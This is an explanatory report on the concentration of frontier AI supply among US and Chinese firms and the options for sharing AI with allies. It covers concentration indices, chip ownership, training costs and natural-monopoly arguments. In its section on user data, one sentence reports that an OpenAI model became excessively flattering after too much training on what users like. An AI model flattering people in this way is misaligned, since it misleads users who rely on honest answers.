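# Concentration of Frontier AI Supply and the Debate over Sharing Advanced AI with Allies

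## What frontier AI is, who supplies it and what sharing it could mean

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. One such model can write software, summarize a contract, analyze laboratory data and look for security holes in a computer network. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and everyone else uses what those companies offer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the two countries "producer states" and all the others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The debate over sharing is about what a producer state, usually the United States, should let its allies have and what it can later take away.

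Two developments made the question urgent in 2026. Leading models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that access to them began to matter for national defense. Then, in June, a US export order led Anthropic, a major American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models from users worldwide, including users in allied countries.

### How a model reaches its users

A model starts out as a huge set of numbers that produces gibberish. Developers train it on images and trillions of words of text by having it predict what comes next and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Later rounds of training reward it for finishing tasks correctly. The final numbers are called the weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

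Running a large model requires a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its K3.1 Pro model on its Kimi site as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up three terabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, so even one running copy needs a group of chips working together. The industry calls chips and data centers "compute". Training a model takes an enormous amount of compute for a few months, while running it takes far less per question but continues for as long as people use it.

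A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes, for example, most likely has hosted access. The notes travel over the internet to a data center, where the model writes a draft that is sent back to the hospital. The hospital has a contract and some software that connects to the service, but it never holds the weights. If the supplier closes the account, the drafts stop that day and nobody on the hospital's staff can restart them. The supplier can also change the model or raise the price.

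The hospital could instead download an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. It contrasts them with models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the supplier's interface. Nobody outside the hospital could then switch off the letters, but the hospital would have to buy or rent chips, find people to run the system, and take responsibility for the safeguards.

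Open weights are also less open than the name suggests. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The hospital can run and adapt its copy indefinitely, but it must wait for the developer to release a better one.

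### The suppliers in December 2026

Three American companies lead in frontier AI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), and their order changes from week to week. A common yardstick is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59, though only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with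 Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a different winner in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth the most, such as chip design, finance and biology. Which model is best therefore depends on the test. The same three companies keep trading places, however, and that is a steadier fact for an ally deciding whom to depend on.

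Other American developers are close behind. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one of the index's office-work tests, as did Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM), and all four release weights. How far they trail closed models depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. The gap in points is even less stable.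 It went from 3 to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved to its new index, which relies more on private test questions.

### The supply chain and three kinds of concentration

A model is the product of a long supply chain. The chain starts upstream with minerals such as gallium and germanium, and China dominates the refining of both. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the type needed for the most advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a few firms, mostly South Korean, supply the fast memory that goes beside them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put the finished chips in data centers and rent out access to them. Model developers and the businesses that build products on their models are downstream, closest to the user. Some companies work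 at several stages of the chain, as Google does by designing its own AI chips, running a cloud and building Gemini.

The hospital deals directly only with the last supplier in the chain. It might buy GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud, one of the routes listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. It would then depend on two American companies, a Taiwanese factory and a Dutch machine, without having a contract with the factory or the machine's maker. Supply can also be disrupted without any government being involved. Woodward and Rogoyski point to shortages of AI chips and memory caused simply by the rush to build.

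People use the word "concentration" for three different conditions along this chain, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Concentration by firm means few companies sell the product. Each of them has power over prices and terms, and if one fails, a large share of users is affected. The usual remedy is more competitors.

Concentration by country means that the sellers answer to the same government, however many of them there are. If the hospital spreads its work across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it is well protected against a price rise or a breakdown at any one of them, but hardly protected against an order from Washington that covers all three. Using four rival Chinese developers would give just as little protection against an order from Beijing. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* treats the United States and China as the two leading hubs of AI development, and Woodward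 and Rogoyski put the two countries' joint share of the relevant computing power at about 90 percent.

The supply of an input is concentrated when every seller needs it and very few suppliers make it. Such an input is a chokepoint because its supplier, or the supplier's government, can stop everyone further down the chain. A country can hold a chokepoint without being a producer state. The Netherlands has no model near the top of the rankings, but it is home to the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. An ally that asks for access to frontier AI may therefore control something that producer states need.

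### A ladder of sharing

"Sharing" frontier AI can mean anything from selling an ally a subscription to building a model together. The table lists six forms, roughly in order of how much control each gives the ally.

| Form of sharing | What the ally gains | What the producer state can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted use | The service that any paying customer gets, with no chips to buy | All of it, at short notice |
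| Early access for safety testers | Warning of a model's dangers before release | Access to the next model, but not what the testers learned |
| Access to restricted models | Abilities that the public lacks, above all in finding software flaws | All further use, but not the repairs already made |
| Running a model in data centers on allied soil | Local control of data, and perhaps reserved capacity | Updates and permission to run; often the running model too |
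| Handing over weights | A model that works without the supplier's consent | Later versions, support and new chips, but not the copy |
| Joint development | Part ownership, and engineers who know how to build the next model | Its own money, staff and chips, and whatever sits on its territory |

More limited forms of access serve different people. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense research institute RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments assessing a model, outside evaluators testing its safety, and security specialists using it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. An ally can have one of these without the others. For example, its testers might learn that an upcoming model can break into hospital networks, while its hospitals still cannot use the model to find their own weak points.

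Testing access is also poorly defined. RUSI notes that developers and evaluators have no shared idea of what counts as adequate access, and that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Most testing arrangements depend on a company's goodwill, but the EU's AI Act gives its AI Office the legal power to demand access to general-purpose models from companies that sell in Europe and to evaluate those models. The Act does not give the EU a right to be supplied with them.

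A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to approved users, usually because it can find security holes in other people's software. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security teams access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI has a similar scheme. An ally with access can fix holes in its systems before attackers find them, and those fixes remain if access ends. But new software brings new holes, so past access becomes less useful over time. Other restrictions only give approved users a short head start. OpenAI, for example, first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying subscribers within days.

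Hosting a model in data centers on allied soil protects the ally more against surveillance than against being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow this distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut off those who depend on it. With local hosting, a hospital's notes stay in the country, although the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. But if the supplier encrypts the weights and keeps the keys, or if its own staff run the system, an order from its home government can stop a model in Frankfurt about as easily as one in Virginia. Who holds the keys and who employs the operators therefore matter more in such a deal than where the data center is.

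Once an ally holds usable weights, the producer state cannot recall them. This attracts the ally but is the producer's main worry, because a thief who copies the weights also keeps them permanently. The weights do age quickly, however. If Washington had arranged for an ally to receive the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 when that model came out at the start of September 2026, Moonshot would have released an open-weight model of the same standard, on Raschka's general measure, 64 days later, free for anyone to download. A single handover therefore gives the ally independence for as long as the copy stays useful, but a lead for perhaps a couple of months. To keep the lead, the ally needs a promise of later versions, which a later government can break.

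Open-weight release is in effect this same rung, offered to the whole world without a treaty. The same limit applies. China's government cannot withdraw the Kimi or DeepSeek models that people have already downloaded, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it could restrict the next generation.

Joint development is the most extensive form of sharing, and its value depends heavily on where the model is trained and who holds the weights. If the partners train the model in an American data center and the weights stay there, American export law governs the other partners' access, and Washington keeps most of the power it has over a hosted service. If each partner holds a full copy, Washington does not keep that power. In both cases the engineers take home what they learned, which no government can revoke. Dependent states could also build a model together without the producer states, and Woodward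 and Rogoyski include pooled regional capability among their recommendations. Washington would then have no model to withdraw, but it could still refuse to license chip exports.

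## How concentrated the supply is, from models down to chips

A government's refusal to share a model or chip with an ally hurts only if the ally has few other suppliers. Economists usually measure supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust agencies use to judge mergers. Analysts can calculate the index across firms or across countries, and much of the disagreement about how concentrated AI is comes from this difference.

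### One market, counted twice

To calculate the index, square each supplier's market share in percent and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. Because shares are squared, a firm with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add a total of 400. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, so a market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which corresponds to five or six equal firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

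Suppose six firms sell AI models. Four are American, with 20, 15, 15 and 10 percent of the market, and two are Chinese, with 25 and 15 percent.

By firm: 400 + 225 + 225 + 100 + 625 + 225 = 1,800

By country: 60² + 40² = 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200

Both lines describe the same market, but the first score is exactly at the US threshold of 1,800, while the second corresponds to fewer than two equal-sized suppliers. Grouping firms by country can never lower the score, and if two countries supply everything, the score is at least 5,000. US officials also set the 1,800 threshold for mergers between firms. Any product that comes from five or fewer countries exceeds it because the lowest possible score is then 2,000, so a country score of 2,000 would be unremarkable.

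### From models to gallium

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the main stages of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. The stages closest to the user have low scores. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, with the largest provider at 19 percent and every other provider below 16 percent. Cloud services score 1,410, and the top three companies together hold 63 percent.

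The scores then rise steeply. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, scores 4,174. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and the largest of them has about 57 percent of the market. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000 because only ASML makes the machines for it. Gallium scores 9,804, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's low-purity supply.

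Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers named in the data, so the scores are lower bounds. This hardly affects the packaging score of 8,100, which is 90², because the remaining 10% of the market could add at most 100 points.

The result for cloud depends on which estimate is used. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, cites a 2023 estimate that gives the three largest cloud providers 74 percent of the world market instead of 63. No matter how those three divide the 74 percent, the index is at least 1,825, just over the threshold. The estimates cover different years and probably define the market differently, so they don't support a confident claim that cloud is above or below the threshold.

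Some chipmaking steps have no concentration index, only a combined share for the leading firms, and for these the pattern is less clear than Akimitsu suggests. Five firms supply 70 percent of chipmaking equipment, which Akimitsu counts as a near-chokepoint. But if the five were of equal size, their shares would add only 980 points to the index, less than the score for model usage. For silicon wafers, where five firms have 90 percent, the same calculation gives 1,620. A stage can look fairly open when measured as a whole even if it includes a machine that nobody can replace.

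A bigger problem with reading the scores as one rising line is that Akimitsu measures models, cloud and chips by firm but minerals by country. The worked example showed how much that switch alone can change a score. The table therefore measures concentration both by firm and by country. Most of the country scores are calculated here from the market shares in Akimitsu's paper, with each firm assigned to its home country.

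| Layer | Score by firm | Score by country | Leading country or territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | about 4,000 | China |
| Model usage on one platform | about 1,150 | about 5,400 | China |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | about 4,000 or more | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 8,100 or more | Taiwan |
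| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Gallium | no figure | 9,804 | China |

Measured by firm, concentration is almost nine times as high in lithography as in model usage. Measured by country, it is less than twice as high, and every layer scores more than double the 1,800 threshold. The steep rise from model usage to lithography is therefore mostly in concentration by firm. A government worried about other governments faces a concentrated supply at every layer, though different governments hold different parts of the chain.

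The index measures how dependent buyers are today but not how long they would stay dependent, which can also differ greatly between layers with nearly the same score. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminum. According to Akimitsu, Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it, and one estimate puts the possible supply from existing ore streams at five times current production. Recovering that gallium would take money and some years to add equipment to plants that already run. There are no comparable half-built alternatives to ASML's machines that investment could complete.

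### How solid are the model figures?

Models get the most attention, but their figures are the least reliable in the table. The score of about 490 by developer comes from the research group Epoch AI's database and counts every frontier model once. That score would make the market as open as one with twenty equal developers. But it gives a minor release the same weight as the latest Claude, and the database defines "frontier" broadly enough to include 164 models in a single year. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg weights Epoch AI's wider list of notable models by the computing power used in training, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

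Akimitsu reports that the score by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. It marks the 2026 figure as provisional because it covers only 23 models, released through July. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16 models from one country, 6 from another and 1 from a third. If two of the leader's 16 had come from the runner-up instead, the score would have been about 4,900. The 2025 figure is more reliable because it covers a full year and 164 models. Chinese organizations released 79 of them and American ones 68, or 48 and 41 percent, which gives a score of about 4,000. That is still well above the 2023 score, so the rise is real, but about 60 percent of it depends on the 23 models from 2026.

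The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. They exclude people who pay Anthropic directly or use ChatGPT on a phone. OpenRouter's users chose a service built for switching between models, so they probably switch more than most.

On July 20, Chinese models had about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter and American ones 33 percent. The Finnish asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, puts the Chinese share at 48 percent at the end of June, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. The share could have risen 18 points in three weeks, since users can easily switch models on the platform, but the two counts may also define usage differently. Either way, a snapshot from OpenRouter is weak evidence of each country's share of worldwide usage.

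Market shares are hard to get, so the OECD counts the developers that offer the best model available at one or more price levels. That number has risen from 2 to 8 in three years, and each developer tends to stay in the group for only a few months. The OECD's count of all language model developers also grew, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

This is the best evidence that the lead in AI models is open to challenge. But it doesn't show that eight companies have made the world's most capable model, because the OECD's list includes a cheap, middling model if nothing better sells at its price. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic and finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

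### Who gets paid

Revenue is distributed very differently from usage. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Evli's figures, again from Bloomberg, divide the August total into about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two, even counting indirect earnings from cloud services and advertising, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

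Those numbers give an index of roughly 4,400 by firm and 8,300 by country. They leave out Google and other large companies that sell AI among many other things, because Epoch AI has so far mostly collected revenue figures for specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google were added, the index by firm would stay above 3,000 whatever its AI revenue. Getting the index below 1,800 would take four more sellers with revenue of around $50 billion a year each.

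The 89 percent share reported in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only startups, so it leaves out Google and Meta. The count includes 34 companies with nearly $80 billion in annualized revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Some of these companies sell applications that run on other companies' models. When they pay OpenAI or Anthropic out of what their customers pay them, the total can include the same dollar twice.

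Chinese developers are ahead on OpenRouter but far behind in sales. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, was at times worth about $128 billion on the stock market this summer, but Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue last year was $106 million. High usage can coexist with low sales because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, and that use does not appear in revenue.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

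Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of AI computing power at about 90 percent, a figure they take from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* bases the figure on data that Epoch AI published in June 2025. According to that data, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

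The 90 percent figure is a year and a half old and describes a sample. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the data, estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

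Better data became available in October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records can show where most of them go next. Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's own production and found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Their combined share is therefore about 82 percent, not 90. The American share is growing, though. It was 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taipei reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share depends heavily on the measure used, since 何 also reports that it has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

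China's share of AI compute is even smaller when measured by ownership rather than location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25 percent, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

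The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million, and the middle estimate would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8 percent. The highest would raise it to about 13 percent. Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's compute, but even at the highest estimate, Chinese companies would have about half as much as Google.

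All of these sources show similarly high concentration by country. Squaring the American and Chinese percentage shares and adding them gives about 5,900 for the old cluster data, 5,300 for the customs data and 5,100 for the ownership data. The last two are minimums because they leave out American companies outside the big five and all other countries.

Chip use also differs from chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind (the part of Google that builds Gemini) 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Together the five used about 30 percent of the world's total, again taking that total to be roughly 20 million.

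OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. An HHI for model developers correctly counts Anthropic and Google as separate competitors, but it doesn't capture Anthropic's dependence on Google for computing because it measures concentration in one layer at a time. An ally that buys from both Anthropic and Google to spread its risk has therefore spread it less than it thinks.

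Nvidia's share of AI chips also depends on what one counts. Akimitsu gives a single firm about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which would mean an index of at least 7,400, and the OECD cites an estimate of 90 percent for Nvidia in 2023. But Epoch AI estimates that Google had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, called TPUs, at the end of 2025. That is about a fifth of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's share of installed capacity must have been below 80 percent. TPUs have been gaining since then, with shipments doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

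This is limited comfort for a country worried about chokepoints. The customs method works because nearly every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan, whoever designed it. The main exception is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

### Which claims depend on the measure

The safest claim is that the United States and China together dominate frontier AI. Their exact share is uncertain, and 90 percent is too precise for compute, but model releases, usage, revenue, chip location and chip ownership all put the two countries far ahead of the rest. Every concentration index by country is about 4,000 or higher for each full year since 2025. It is equally safe to say that a few chipmaking steps have one dominant supplier. Fewer datasets support this claim, but the facts are simpler, since ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines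 by any measure.

China leads in the number of models released and in usage on OpenRouter, while the United States leads in revenue by about ten to one and in compute by at least seven to one. Revenue and compute deserve more weight for an ally choosing a long-term supplier, because revenue funds the next model and compute is needed to run it. Releases and usage are better evidence of what an ally could switch to immediately.

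The popular claim that a handful of firms control AI is the least settled. The concentration score by firm is 490 by number of models, 1,150 by requests on one platform and more than 3,000 by dollars spent. The dollar figure probably comes closest to how businesses buy AI today, but the OECD's data suggest that the top firms could lose their place quickly. Spending can be concentrated even when the leaders change often, if customers spend heavily with whichever firm is currently best.

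A supplier's country can depend on whether it is assigned by ownership or location. An American company's data center in Frankfurt, for example, is listed as American in ownership data but German in customs data. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and count each country's positions twice, once by where companies have their headquarters and once by where the work happens. Switzerland has nine positions by headquarters and one by territory, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither count alone establishes government control.

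## Why so few firms can build frontier models

A developer bears most of the cost of a frontier model before the model has any customers. Experiments, the final training run and researchers' salaries are fixed costs, meaning they are the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Each answer adds a small cost for chips and electricity. A developer with many customers can spread its fixed costs over more users than a small one can, which gives it economies of scale. It also gets economies of scope, because the same model can edit a report, check computer code and plan a holiday. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect the economies of scope to be very large.

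Few firms can build frontier AI models because the fixed costs are growing unusually fast and the necessary chips and people are scarce. High fixed costs alone don't explain the small number, since many other industries with high fixed costs still have dozens of firms.

### Training and research

The cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Each year, developers use five times as much compute, but chip performance per dollar improves by only about 49 percent. If the trend holds, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run today will need about $12 billion for its successor in two years.

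Other estimates are lower. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth at 2 to 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is only about a doubling each year. The chart uses Epoch AI's database, which may lack the most expensive recent runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025.

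The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025, so research and training would have taken about $8 billion, excluding salaries. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A new firm has to pay for many failed experiments before it has a model it can sell.

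### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the buildings and equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI puts that total at $13 billion if the chips go out of date in three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Microsoft's Fairwater complex, one of the biggest projects, will cost more than $100 billion when complete, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

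The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use imply a bill of about $0.6 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. Getting that much power to one place is harder than paying for it because, as Akimitsu points out, the grid cannot connect new supply quickly. Building a gigawatt site takes about two years.

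A new developer can rent chips instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but it has to compete with those companies for them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the nearly $700 billion the big cloud companies are investing this year still will not meet demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Extra money cannot end the shortage quickly because so few companies package the chips or make their memory.

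Scarcity favors the companies that can commit the most money furthest in advance. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total. Within five years they have about 80 percent, leaving the rest for every other user of AI chips. This is not a forecast, but both companies did grow faster than the industry in 2025.

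### Researchers, user data and cloud partners

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and learning takes years. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of chips and good colleagues, so, as Korinek and Vipra observe, a new company often has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Meta did this in 2025, offering enormous pay and promising industry-leading compute. The leaders can also afford to bid high. In May 2026 Anthropic had about $14 million in annual revenue per employee, more than any large public technology company.

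Data from users is probably a weaker barrier. A popular model could collect more conversations, learn from them, improve and become more popular still. But *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts. Engineers can write such problems without any customers. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering. User data could matter more again if models have to learn jobs that nobody can simulate well, and Goldstein and Salib give the example of an electrician's work.

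Cloud companies both supply AI startups with computing power and invest in them. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company with its own models could use such a deal to stifle a rival. Goldstein and Salib see the investments simply as a source of capital and say that neither startup belongs to its backers. OpenAI has since signed deals with Google and Amazon too, so it depends less on Microsoft. The partnerships, which the US Federal Trade Commission has also studied, helped OpenAI and Anthropic overtake much richer companies, but a third startup would need a similar backer, and there are only a few.

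### How many firms the market can carry

A simple model combines these costs with the size of the market. Suppose N equal firms share yearly revenue R. After paying to serve its customers, each keeps a fraction m of its sales. A model stays competitive for T years, and each generation costs F in research and training. A firm then earns RmT/N from one generation and has to recover F, so the number of firms that can break even is:

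N = RmT/F

As an illustration, if the market has annual revenue of $60 billion and a 50% margin, and each model generation stays competitive for half a year, the market yields $15 billion per generation to cover fixed costs. That is enough for five firms if each has a fixed cost of $3 billion per generation. The table uses different inputs.

| Change from the starting case | N | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|
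| None | 5 | Five |
| Fixed cost doubles to $6 billion | 2.5 | Two |
| Price war cuts the margin to 0.2 | 2 | Two |
| Models stay competitive for only three months | 2.5 | Two |
| Revenue and fixed cost both triple | 5 | Five |

The last row matters most for the future. Rising costs reduce the number of firms only if costs grow faster than revenue, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster. This year revenue grew faster. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold between January and August, while training costs take a full year to grow that much.

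More current figures give a result similar to the table's. If Anthropic splits its compute between research and customers as OpenAI did in 2025, it spends about $10 billion on research every six months. With Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $105 billion, and the same assumed margin and lifetime, N is 2.6. Including Google's AI sales would raise N, and including salaries would lower it. The result is suspiciously close to the three companies that lead. Because the margin is a guess, the estimate shows only that a market this size could plausibly support so few.

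The model omits a good deal. Firms have unequal resources, and Google can pay for Gemini with advertising revenue. The margin also depends on the number of firms, because each new rival pushes prices down. Developers choose F, and when the market grows they may spend the extra revenue on bigger training runs, leaving no room for a newcomer. Shorter model lifetimes don't always reduce the number of firms. If a company releases models twice as often and spends half as much on each, T and F both halve and N stays the same.

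The calculation also leaves out investors' willingness to wait for profits. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which puts m near zero and implies that the market could support no firms. The companies survived because investors paid for the training in the hope of later profits.

### The natural-monopoly argument and the entrants since

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is total cost and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. If total cost is a fixed amount F plus a constant cost for each answer, the condition always holds, because a second firm must also pay F. How much this matters in practice depends on how large F is compared with the other costs.

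In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly. GPT-4 was then well ahead of every rival. Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, an American research organization, examined this question in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way developers build models and applied them to the market at the time.

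That market changed quickly. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. They now described competition as fierce but kept the warning. They pointed out that many online platforms had also gone through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began earning monopoly profits.

New firms have continued to enter the field. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which was far better than the original GPT-4, for just over $5 million. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible, but Goldstein and Salib argue that others can now repeat the training run without repeating that research. In July 2026,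 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small for a market this size. They compare about $1 billion to train GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second firm sharing the same customers would raise the industry's costs from $6 billion to $7 billion. But this comparison counts only the training run as a fixed cost. If OpenAI spent $8 billion on research compute in 2025 and as much on serving users, a second firm that repeated all the research would raise the total from $16 billion to $24 billion. A company that stops doing this research soon falls behind, so the estimate that includes it better reflects the cost of staying at the frontier.

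Musk's company, one of the best-funded entrants, shows how hard it can be to stay at the frontier. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire first Colossus data center and part of the second to Anthropic, a company it set out to beat, for up to $15 billion a year. It is still building models and expanding Colossus 2.

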